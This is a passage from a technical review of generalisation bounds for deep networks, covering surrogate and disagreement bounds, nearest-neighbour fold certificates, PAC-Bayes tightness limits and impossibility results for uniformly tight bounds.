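The groups also disagree about how to choose the cells. The theorem requires the partition to be chosen independently of the training set. According to Bazinet and colleagues, Than and Phan broke this condition by clustering the training images. The ImageNet bounds in the table avoid the problem by using random points or validation images. When Bazinet and colleagues tried random cells, the only valid choice without extra data, the bounds were vacuous on both datasets. They got 86.6% and 90.6% by clustering images not used in training.

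### A counterexample to the theorem

More seriously, Than and Phan state their theorem for a network that may depend on the sample, and in that form it is false. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, a training error of 4.8%. Randomising the labels doesn't change the images, so the counts $n_i$ and the penalty stay the same. The bound with random cells would therefore be about 41%, but the true error rate of any classifier on random labels from 1,000 classes is 99.9%.

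A lookup table is an even simpler counterexample. Suppose it returns the right label for each training image and a wrong label for every other image. Its training error is zero and its risk is essentially 100%, but the formula gives 37%.

The proof conditions on the trained network and then wrongly treats the training examples in each cell as independent draws from the distribution. They are not, because the network was trained on them. For instance, if we know that the network fits all of them, we know that each of their losses is zero. The step is valid for a network chosen before the sample is drawn, but the held-out bound also applies to such a network, and with 1.28 million examples Hoeffding's version adds only 0.1 percentage points to the observed error.

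The ImageNet figures are therefore not certificates. All 30 test errors lie below their bounds, but this only means none of these networks has a generalisation gap above 26 points, which was already known from the test set.

### Bounding a network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues take a different route, through a surrogate predictor with a good bound of its own. Earlier bounds of this type, by Suzuki and colleagues in 2020 and Hsu and colleagues in 2021, contained constants that nobody could compute. The new method needs only one elementary fact. If the target network $f$ gets an image wrong, then either the surrogate $h$ also gets it wrong or the two give different answers. Hence

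$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\left[f(x)\ne h(x)\right].$$

The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. If $f$ and $h$ disagree on $k$ of $m$ fresh images, the exact binomial tail gives an upper limit on their true rate of disagreement, as it does for the error rate in the held-out bound. If the surrogate's own bound and this limit each fail with probability at most $\delta$, their sum is an upper bound on $R(f)$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

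The bound depends on $f$ only through its answers, so $f$ can have any architecture and be trained by any method. The random-label argument does not rule out this approach, because if the labels were random, the surrogate's risk would be at chance level and any valid bound on it would be at least that high.

In the experiments, the disagreement set contained 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10, all from the standard training sets but withheld from training. The targets were a small convolutional network with a test error of 0.50% on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate.

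| Surrogate | Source of its own bound | Target's bound, MNIST | Target's bound, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | Held-out bound | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Stochastic network | PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed network | Compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | Sample compression | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Network trained on a selected subset | Sample compression | 21.5% | 81.7% |

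Sample compression bounds are related to the compression bounds for weights. If a training algorithm can reproduce a network from a few of the training examples, those examples are a short description of the network, and the complexity term is roughly the logarithm of the number of subsets of that size. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm builds such a subset during training. The last row uses the best of three methods that select informative subsets. A random subset needs no complexity term because its choice does not depend on the data, and the remaining examples give an ordinary held-out bound.

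All of these bounds are far lower than the norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18, which exceeded $10^{21}$%. The simplest surrogate gave the lowest bound on both datasets.

### What certified the surrogates?

The PAC-Bayes and compression surrogates are closer to the random-subset surrogate than their names suggest. For the CIFAR-10 stochastic network, Bazinet and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on 60% or 70% of the training images and used the rest for the PAC-Bayes bound. The KL divergence of the posterior from this trained prior was only 1.6 nats. For the compressed surrogate, they trained on half of the images, and describing everything learned afterwards took about 30 bytes. Those bytes describe only a small adjustment to a network whose 11 million weights the bound treats as given.

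Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed CIFAR-10 network improved "only marginally", if at all, after pretraining. Lotfi and colleagues had earlier objected that bounds with trained priors amount to testing a network on data it hasn't seen, and this objection applies to the three lowest CIFAR-10 bounds in the table.

Disagreement accounts for about half of the total in both cases.

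| CIFAR-10 surrogate | Its test error | Its own bound | Added for disagreement | Target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic network | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.1 points | 28.1% |
| Compressed network | 15.0% | 20.2% | 14.9 points | 35.1% |

More unlabelled data would help only a little. On MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues found that the bound hardly improved beyond one or two thousand images. The inequality itself is a larger source of looseness. If the surrogate gets an image wrong and the target gets it right, the bound counts that image twice, as a surrogate error and as a disagreement. Even with unlimited data, the bound would exceed the target's risk by twice the share of such images, plus the share on which both are wrong in different ways, so it can never fall below $2R(h)-R(f)$. Calculated from the test errors, this minimum is about 17% for the stochastic surrogate and 24% for the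 compressed one, while the target's test error is 5.8%. For the bound to be tight, the surrogate has to be nearly as accurate as the target, and such a surrogate is usually almost as hard to certify as the target.

Using the 9,000 images in the CIFAR-10 disagreement set with their labels would give a far tighter bound for the ResNet-18, a held-out bound of about 6.4% at 99% confidence. Those labels were available in this experiment, so the method is worthwhile only where unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

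### Imitation and quantisation

A surrogate can also learn to imitate the target on the unlabelled data. Both terms of the bound must then hold for every possible surrogate at once, so the description length counts twice. Bazinet and colleagues tried this on the task of classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The targets were GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model. The surrogates started from public pretrained weights, which had been trained without the labelled reviews, and took about 2 kB to describe beyond those weights. The error bounds for both targets were below the 50% expected from guessing.

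The results varied more on the Huber loss, a smooth measure of error that cannot exceed 0.18 here. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a bound of 0.152, because its surrogate matched it less closely.

The disagreement limit is also useful without a certified surrogate. Rounding a network's weights to 4 bits saves memory and time but might make the network less accurate. For both language models, the best 4-bit versions had a disagreement limit of about 2%, so rounding could change the error rate by at most about two percentage points. This is perhaps the most practical result in the paper, because the comparison requires neither labels nor a bound on either version's error.

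### Nearest neighbours and folds

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains lower bounds on CIFAR-10 by comparing the network in use with networks trained on most of the same data. Its four-step method also uses the network's representation of an image, which is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the final linear classifier.

1. Divide the training set into five equal parts, or folds. For each fold, train a "fold network" on the other four with the same settings as the network in use.

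2. Build a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier from the fold network's representation. It labels a new image by a majority vote among the $k$ training images with the most similar representations.

3. On the fold left out, measure the error rate $\hat E$ of the nearest-neighbour classifier and the rate $\hat D$ at which it disagrees with the fold network.

4. On separate unlabelled images, measure the rate $\hat S$ at which the fold network disagrees with the network in use, which trained on all five folds.

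The network in use can be wrong only if the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong or one of the two disagreements occurs. With probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$, its risk is therefore at most

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\hat E,c)+\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\hat D,c)+\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\hat S,c'),$$

$$c=\frac{\ln(2qJ/\delta)+\ln(n_J+1)}{n_J},\qquad c'=\frac{\ln(J/\delta')+\ln(m+1)}{m},$$

where $J=5$ is the number of folds, $n_J$ the number of examples in one, $q$ the number of values of $k$ tried, and $m$ the number of unlabelled images. The formula holds for every fold and every listed $k$ at once, so Göring and colleagues could report the lowest value. They used the standard test images, without their labels, for step 4.

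| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six fully connected layers | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

Unlike the partition-based figures, these bounds are valid, because the images in the held-out fold are fresh data for both the fold network and its nearest-neighbour classifier, and the unlabelled images are fresh for every network. The bounds for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 are above the error rate of random guessing. The others are well below it, and they apply to networks with full accuracy and ordinary weights. Without a trained prior, Lotfi and colleagues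 obtained a CIFAR-100 bound of 94.6% for a compressed network.

The cost is five extra training runs for each certified network, which Göring and colleagues acknowledge would be considerable for ImageNet.

### Is the nearest-neighbour step needed?

The held-out fold is labelled and was not used to train the fold network, so its labels could be used to bound that network's error directly, without a nearest-neighbour classifier. On any set of images, the fold network's error rate is at most $\hat E+\hat D$, for the same reason that a target's error is at most its surrogate's error plus their disagreement. The binary KL inverse preserves this ordering, so at the same confidence the direct bound is never looser than the one that uses the nearest-neighbour classifier.

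Göring and colleagues don't report the direct bound, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they report a nearest-neighbour error of 5.7%, a disagreement of 1.8% between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the fold network, and a disagreement of 1.2% between the fold and full networks. These appear to be raw rates, because they add up to 8.7%, and confidence corrections raise the total to about 11.7%, close to the reported average of 12.4%. The fold network's error on the fold must therefore lie between 3.9% and 7.5%. If it is 5%, adding the term for disagreement between the fold and full networks to a direct held-out bound gives about 8%.

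So the useful part of the certificate is the comparison between a network tested on fresh data and one trained on everything. The random-subset surrogate of Bazinet and colleagues works the same way. Its bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 17.4%, compared with 13.0% here. The improvement probably comes from the larger training sets, as the nearest-neighbour step cannot explain it. Each fold network trained on 40,000 images, while a random subset contained at most 18,000. A surrogate trained on more data is more accurate and agrees more often with the target.

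Unlike a plain held-out bound, this comparison lets the network in use train on every labelled example and needs no labels for the additional images. If the labels of the 10,000 test images are available, though, the held-out bound for the ResNet-50 is about 4.7%.

The nearest-neighbour step may still be useful for diagnosis. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%. The large last term means that leaving out a fifth of the data changed many of the network's answers, which cannot be inferred from its test error of 37.1% alone.

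### The ImageNet figure

Göring and colleagues also report a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet. This is much lower than any bound the compression methods achieved there, but it applies to a different kind of predictor, a nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier uses the representation from DINOv2, a large image model that others had already trained, without further training. Göring and colleagues used 40,000 of the ImageNet validation images as its reference set and tested it on the other 10,000. Its error rate was 20.9%, and they used the binary KL inverse to calculate the 23.1% bound from this.

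This is a held-out bound on a nearest-neighbour classifier, not a network with its own final layer, and it doesn't use either kind of disagreement. Langford's exact bound for a single $k$ fixed in advance would be slightly lower, about 21.6%. The same applies to their bound of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features.

These experiments do show how much a representation matters when the number of weights stays the same. The nearest-neighbour bound on CIFAR-10 error was 20.1% with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 65.8% with a ResNet-18 whose weights were random. Even the higher bound is below the 90% error expected from random guessing.

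Göring and colleagues present bounds on ImageNet-V2, a test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, as an extension to distribution shift. These bounds exceeded the measured errors by about 5.5 points instead of 2.2. The researchers attribute the wider margin to a harder setting, but it is what the formula gives for a smaller sample. The bound uses a fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images, or 2,000. The reference and evaluation images both came from ImageNet-V2, so the bound assumes no shift between them.

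### Experiments on the representation

Göring and colleagues used the separate terms to study double descent, a pattern in which test error rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data and falls again as it grows further. They trained ResNet-18 networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily with width. Only the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network showed a sharp peak, near the size at which the network could just fit the data. They conclude that the peak in test error arises in the final linear layer, and that the representation keeps improving as width increases.

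This is a measurement rather than an application of the bound. It uses the labels of the test images, picks the value of $k$ with the lowest test error at each width, and leaves out the comparison between fold and full networks. The paper also describes the test error as the sum of the two remaining terms, although their sum is only an upper limit on it. The nearest-neighbour curve may have no hump for a simpler reason. A vote among up to 21 neighbours can override a few wrong labels, whereas a network that fits every training label has to reproduce them.

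In a second experiment, they damaged the representation on purpose. They trained networks with six fully connected layers on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty for similar representations of images with the same label:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\left(\bar h(x_i)^\top\bar h(x_j)\right)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ contains the pairs of different training images with the same label, and $\bar h(x)$ is a hidden layer's output rescaled to length 1. The penalty is lowest when images of the same digit have representations at right angles to each other. The penalty does not directly restrict the network's answers, and training accuracy stayed near 100%. But test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing, and the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse too. This happened with all four activation functions tested, though the timing differed.

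Göring and colleagues take this as evidence that the grouping of classes in the representation causes generalisation. An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, and the experiment shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly while its representation is useless for new images. But the penalty acts on every hidden layer and is strong enough to change almost everything about how the network computes its answers, so other properties that matter for generalisation could have deteriorated too. The experiment also included only one training run per activation function.

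They also added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the network's accuracy to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on its representation still had 84% accuracy. They suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds with noisy weights can be loose because the final layer tolerates noise poorly, even when the representation tolerates it well.

### Bounds that hold on average

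Information theory offers another way to bound networks trained by ordinary SGD. In the conditional mutual information framework, which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, the experimenter draws $n$ pairs of labelled examples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. If the trained network treats the two members of a pair alike, nobody can tell from the network how the coin landed. If it has memorised its training examples, the coin tosses are easy to recover. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the network and the coin tosses, given the pairs. For a loss between 0 and 1,

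$$\mathbb E\left[R(h)-\hat R(h)\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}.$$

There are $n$ coin tosses, so $I$ is at most $n\ln2$. If a network reveals all of them, the limit is 118%, which is vacuous. Later versions measure only what the network's losses reveal about the tosses, which is less than what its weights reveal. Bazinet and colleagues credit this approach, and a 2022 paper by Hellström and Durisi in particular, with non-vacuous bounds for SGD.

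Many of these bounds limit only the average gap, so they do not certify one trained network. Others hold with high probability for a single run, but Bazinet and colleagues point out that they limit the error on the unused members of the pairs instead of the true risk. The method also requires labels for those unused examples, and anyone with $n$ fresh labelled examples can apply the held-out bound directly to the trained network.

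A related group of bounds replaces SGD with a mathematical model of it, usually a process that adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The noise limits how much the final weights can reveal about any one example. Real SGD gets its randomness mainly from the order in which it processes the training examples, which is not Gaussian noise. A bound proved for the model applies to an actual network only if the model accurately describes how that network was trained, which the proof does not establish. Lampert and colleagues avoid this assumption by training with DP-SGD, which does add Gaussian noise at every step, but this lowers accuracy.

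## How close to the test error can a bound come?

The simplest measure of tightness is slack, the bound minus the measured test error of the same predictor. Two others are the ratio of the bound to the test error, and the distance between the bound and the held-out bound that the same data would give. Which of two bounds is tighter can depend on the measure used.

### Three measures of tightness

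In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared 14 PAC-Bayes bounds with trained priors, taken from experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and others, with held-out bounds for the prior networks at the same 96.5% confidence. The table shows three of the cases, one of them on Mammography, a small medical dataset. The test errors are for the prior networks, but the certified networks had nearly the same test errors in the two image experiments.

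| Dataset | Bound | Held-out bound | Test error | Slack (points) | Ratio | Distance from held-out bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 2.2% | 2.02% | 1.5% | 0.7 | 1.47 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 16.67% | 15.60% | 14.90% | 1.77 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

Slack favours the MNIST bound, the ratio favours CIFAR-10, and the distance from the held-out bound favours Mammography.

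The ratio of the bound to the test error is the natural measure for someone who has to plan for errors. Someone using the MNIST bound would prepare for about 50% more errors than the test error implies, compared with 12% more for CIFAR-10. But the ratio stops being useful when the test error is close to zero. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, the ratio is infinite even for the exact held-out bound of 0.03%.

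Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, also measure closeness in relative terms and report that their bounds agree with the true test error on MNIST to within 22% on average. However, these bounds depend on the geometry of both the training and test sets, so they are not comparable with a certificate computed from training data alone.

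Slack has a different weakness. Some of it is unavoidable, because any valid bound has to allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. On MNIST, the held-out bound has a slack of 0.16 points, so only the other 0.35 points come from the PAC-Bayes method. The test error is also an estimate. With 10,000 images, an error of 1.04% has a standard error of 0.1 points, so differences in slack of that size mean little.

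The distance from the held-out bound removes the unavoidable part, but it depends on how one computes the held-out bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues used each prior network's test error in place of its error on the bound set. If one uses the finished networks' errors on the bound set instead, the distances fall to about 0.1 points for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, and Mammography no longer clearly comes first. (They also assumed 18,000 images in the CIFAR-10 bound set instead of 15,000, which changes the held-out bound by less than 0.1 points.)

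### The held-out bound as the standard

The held-out bound is the baseline to improve on because it applies to any predictor, has no complexity term and is the lowest valid limit for a given error count without further assumptions. It was lower than the PAC-Bayes bound in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was the Electricity dataset, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the held-out bound was 22.9%. For the same error rate and sample size, the KL form of the PAC-Bayes bound is always higher than the held-out bound. The certified predictor must therefore have had an error of about 21% on the bound set, below the 22.1% used in the held-out bound. The predictor may have learned from those examples, or they may have been easier.

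The gap has not closed since. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as "significantly weaker" than estimates from a train/test split.

A held-out bound requires labelled examples that can't be used for training. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, people typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing. At 95% confidence, a classifier with no errors needs about 300 held-out examples for a bound of 1%. A classifier with a 10% error rate needs about 2,700 for a bound within one percentage point of that rate, and about 10,300 for one within half a point.

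On MNIST, 2,700 images are less than 5% of the training set, so holding them out would barely affect the classifier. With only 30 labelled examples, each one held out for testing makes the classifier noticeably worse. A bound that lets training use all the data is therefore most likely to beat a test-set bound when labelled data is scarce.

### A limit on the usual PAC-Bayes proof

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked how low PAC-Bayes bounds can go for small samples. The KL divergence dominates the complexity term in large samples, but the smaller terms matter when there are few examples. One of these in Maurer's version of the theorem is $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which is 2.4 nats for 30 examples, slightly more than the 2.3 nats added by requiring 90% confidence.

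Suppose a classifier makes one error on 18 fresh examples. At 90% confidence, the exact held-out bound is about 20%, and the binary KL inverse gives about 24%. Maurer's bound gives about 35%, even when the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL divergence is zero.

Maurer's proof also works with other convex functions $\Delta(q,p)$ in place of the relative entropy $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$. The general theorem, which Foong and colleagues take from earlier work by Germain and others, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

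$$\Delta\left(\hat R(Q),R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(\mathcal I_\Delta(n)/\delta)}{n},$$

$$\mathcal I_\Delta(n)=\sup_{r\in[0,1]}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom nk r^k(1-r)^{n-k}e^{n\Delta(k/n,\,r)}.$$

A function $\Delta$ that grows faster gives a tighter limit on $R(Q)$, but it also raises the penalty $\mathcal I_\Delta(n)$. Foong and colleagues prove that the penalty always cancels the advantage, because for every convex $\Delta$,

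$$\Delta(q,p)-\frac{\ln\mathcal I_\Delta(n)}{n}\le\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p).$$

So no choice of $\Delta$ can give a bound below

$$\underline p=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The quantity $\underline p$ is Maurer's bound without the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. Nobody has proved that it is a valid bound. A family of bounds by Catoni, with one adjustable parameter, reaches $\underline p$ if one picks the best parameter after seeing the data, but the theorem requires the parameter to be fixed in advance.

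The result means that a better $\Delta$ could barely tighten the bounds for large networks. Removing the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, about 6 nats, would lower a bound like Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% by only 0.01 percentage points.

For small samples, the general theorem also can't match the exact binomial held-out bound, even in the simplest case, where the posterior equals the prior. In that case $\underline p$ is the KL version of the held-out bound, which is looser. Foong and colleagues leave open whether some other PAC-Bayes bound can match the exact bound, and whether $\underline p$ is attainable, a question that goes back to Langford's 2002 thesis. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) returns to the extra term and examines whether PAC-Bayes can match the Occam's razor bound for a single classifier.

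One way round the limit is to change the part of the proof that produces the KL divergence. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) replaces it with a different divergence. For large samples, the penalty is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)+\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is at most 1, and the saving is large when the posterior is close to the prior. Dziugaite and Roy's posteriors were thousands of nats from their priors, where the distance is almost certainly close to 1 and there is little to save.

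### Experiments with 30 and 60 examples

Foong and colleagues then measured how low they could make the bounds in practice. Each task was to separate two classes of points on a line, given 30 or 60 labelled examples. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce priors and posteriors that minimised the average PAC-Bayes bound. In one version, they optimised the function $\Delta$ as well. They trained other networks to produce classifiers for the held-out bound. They then computed all the bounds on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence, setting aside 0% to 80% of the examples to train the prior or, for the held-out bound, the classifier.

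With 40% of the examples used for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any held-out bound from the binary KL inverse. But the exact held-out bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was the lowest. The learned $\Delta$, the best Catoni bound and the limit $\underline p$ gave almost identical values, so a poor choice of $\Delta$ does not explain why the PAC-Bayes bounds were looser than the exact held-out bound.

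The held-out method gave the best certificate, but its classifier was not the most accurate. At the 40% split, its true error rate was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier. The held-out method trained on only 12 of the 30 examples, whereas the PAC-Bayes posterior could use all 30. That method is the better choice here only if having the lowest guaranteed error rate matters more than the classifier's actual accuracy.

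These conditions favoured PAC-Bayes because the prior was tuned on 80,000 similar tasks, which someone with only 30 real examples would not have. The tasks were also one-dimensional, and Foong and colleagues caution that more realistic data might give different results.

### How much of the prior must lie on good predictors?

If a better $\Delta$ can't help, a tighter PAC-Bayes bound needs a better prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the lowest value any posterior can achieve depends on the prior only through the distribution of training error among predictors drawn from it.

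Favouring one predictor over another with the same training error does not improve the bound. If we spread the posterior's probability over all predictors with that error, in proportion to the prior, the average training error stays the same and the KL divergence cannot rise. The number of weights therefore affects the bound only by changing how probable predictors with low training error are under the prior. This may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the KL divergence did not grow with network size when they trained the prior on part of the data.

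It follows that a low bound requires the prior to give enough probability to predictors with a low training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate the amount for a bound that, with its parameter set to the best value, equals the square-root form

$$\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

To obtain a bound of $G$, the KL divergence can be at most $2nG^2-\ln(1/\delta)$, even if the posterior makes no training errors. With 60,000 examples, $G=1.5\%$ and 96.5% confidence, this is 23.6 nats. Restricting the prior to a region of probability $v$ gives a posterior with a KL divergence of $\ln(1/v)$ nats, so $v$ must be at least $e^{-23.6}$, or about $5\times10^{-11}$. The proved theorem is slightly weaker and requires the prior to assign a probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to predictors with a training error below 1.65%.

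They argue that this condition is demanding, even though the number is tiny. If a classifier guessed every MNIST label at random, its chance of an error rate below 1.65% would be less than $10^{-50{,}000}$. Even if the prior sorted the images perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, and only had to guess the digit for each group, the chance of getting all 20 right would be $10^{-20}$, which is far below the threshold.

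The threshold is much lower for the bounds researchers actually use. With Maurer's bound, the same 1.5% requires a probability of only about $10^{-21}$ on predictors with a training error of at most 1%, or about $10^{-390}$ on predictors with no training errors. The prior with 20 groups would give a bound of about 0.1% under Maurer's bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would relax the requirement, but the difference is large enough to undermine their numerical example.

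Their general theorem still holds, and existing priors don't meet even the relaxed condition. A probability of $10^{-390}$ corresponds to a KL divergence of about 900 nats. The convolutional MNIST network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified without a trained prior had a divergence of about 6,200 nats. This doesn't prove that good networks are too rare under the random prior, because a Gaussian posterior is not the best possible one. However, no one has found a posterior that comes close.

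### Can one formula be tight for every network?

"Tight" has another meaning in theoretical papers. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls a bound tight if some learning algorithm attains it, so nobody can improve it for all algorithms at once. A bound can be tight in this sense and still be far above the test error of a particular network.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider a much stronger property. They call a bound tight if it is close to the risk with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution. Their title is a reply to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 complexity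 measures on them. Some measures failed surprisingly, and others looked promising. According to Gastpar and colleagues, none of the bounds in that study was uniformly tight.

To find out whether better proofs could change this, they replaced bounds with a more general object, an estimator $\mathcal E$ that may return any number at all. A class of classifiers is $(\varepsilon,\delta,n)$-estimable if some $\mathcal E$ satisfies

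$$\left|\mathcal E(h,S)-R(h)\right|<\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set $S$ of $n$ examples. Here $h$ is the classifier that the algorithm learns from $S$. The condition must hold for every algorithm and for every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. If there is no such estimator, there is no uniformly tight bound based on $h$ and $S$ either.

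They prove that if the class has a large VC dimension $d$ and $n\le d/2$, every estimator is wrong by at least about $1/8$ in roughly half of the cases they consider. The proof compares two algorithms on $d$ inputs that the class shatters, with random labels:

- The first ignores its training examples and always outputs the same classifier, which happens to be the correct one. Its risk is zero.
- The second outputs a random classifier from among those that fit the training examples. It can only guess on the inputs it hasn't seen, so its risk is typically at least $(d-n)/(2d)$.

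In both cases the estimator receives a random labelling and $n$ examples that agree with it. These inputs don't distinguish the two cases, so the estimator has to return the same value for both. That value is wrong by at least $(d-n)/(4d)$ in at least one case, which is $1/8$ when $n=d/2$ and approaches $1/4$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. A valid upper bound has to cover the guessing algorithm, so its slack for the other algorithm is at least 25 percentage points when $n=d/2$, and this minimum approaches 50 when $n$ is much smaller than $d$.

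The result is more general than Nagarajan and Kolter's, which concerned only uniform convergence. But it depends on averaging over random labellings, and real labels are not random. The theorem shows that a formula that is tight for some combinations of network and dataset must be loose for many others. Gastpar and colleagues stress that it does not imply that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset.

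### Bounds that depend on the training algorithm

The two algorithms in this proof are easy to tell apart if the estimator knows which one produced the classifier. Gastpar and colleagues therefore give the estimator a full description of the algorithm, and find a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its error rate can be estimated.

Their example uses parity functions. A parity function selects some of the $d$ bits of its input and returns 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm has a preferred set of $2^n$ parity functions and always outputs one of them if any fits its $n$ examples. If the true function is in the set, the algorithm has a good chance of finding it. But a true function outside the set can produce the same training data, because its examples will often fit one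 of the preferred functions by coincidence. The algorithm then outputs a function that is wrong on half of all inputs.

For $n<d$, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate of this algorithm's risk is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. In a similar problem with 11 labels, every estimate is off by at least 45 points with probability above 40%, so it is hardly better than a coin toss. They point out that neural networks can represent parity functions, and that SGD can learn some of them with certain architectures. However, learning parity functions is still very different from classifying photographs.

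### Which computed bounds escape?

Held-out bounds avoid this limitation because they use labelled examples beyond the training set, which would distinguish the correct classifier from the guessing one. Gastpar and colleagues exclude validation sets from their question for this reason, and also because they regard validation as a measurement after the fact rather than a theory of learning.

The trade-off remains, however, because checking the error uses up training examples. In the parity problem, an algorithm could limit its preferred set to $2^{n-k}$ functions, learn from $n-k$ examples and use the other $k$ to check the result. A wrong function passes this check with probability $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a thousand for $k=10$. This makes the error easy to estimate, but the algorithm can learn only a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the functions it could otherwise learn.

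PAC-Bayes bounds with trained priors avoid this limitation in a similar way. They use the fact that the prior was trained without the bound set, which can't be determined from the final network. The surrogate methods of Bazinet and colleagues and Göring and colleagues use fresh unlabelled images as well as networks trained on part of the data. These bounds are loose when training on the last part of the data changes the network a lot, as it did for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

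Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds with a data-independent prior cannot be uniformly tight, because they depend only on the learned predictor, the training set and a code or prior fixed in advance. For example, if an algorithm always output a correct labelling that had no short description, its risk would be zero but its compression bound would be vacuous. These bounds can still be fairly tight for networks that have a short description under the code or high probability under the prior, such as the compressed MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues, for which the bound is 11.6%.

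Gastpar and colleagues argue that their theorem also covers bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight norms and flatness. They accept that others may disagree, for example because the theorem's definition of overparameterisation may not fit the cases of interest. They also mention the reply that uniform tightness may not matter, since anyone can check whether a bound is tight on a trained network. This reply is convincing if the goal is to certify one network, but less so if the goal is to predict which networks will generalise, because checking the bound requires the test error that it was supposed to predict.

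They recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models state explicit assumptions about either the data distribution or the algorithm. Work on both the general problem and the algorithm-dependent approach continued in 2026. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) cites their study of estimability as its closest precursor and connects the problem to the much older problem of estimating the chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen.

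*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses formal verification, which computes guaranteed limits on what a program can do, to find a set containing all the weights that training could reach. From this set, it derives a stability bound for a specific algorithm and dataset in a fixed number of training runs. The bound is non-vacuous if the set is bounded, but it limits only the expected generalisation gap, so it does not certify an individual trained network.

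## Does a tight bound explain why a network generalises?

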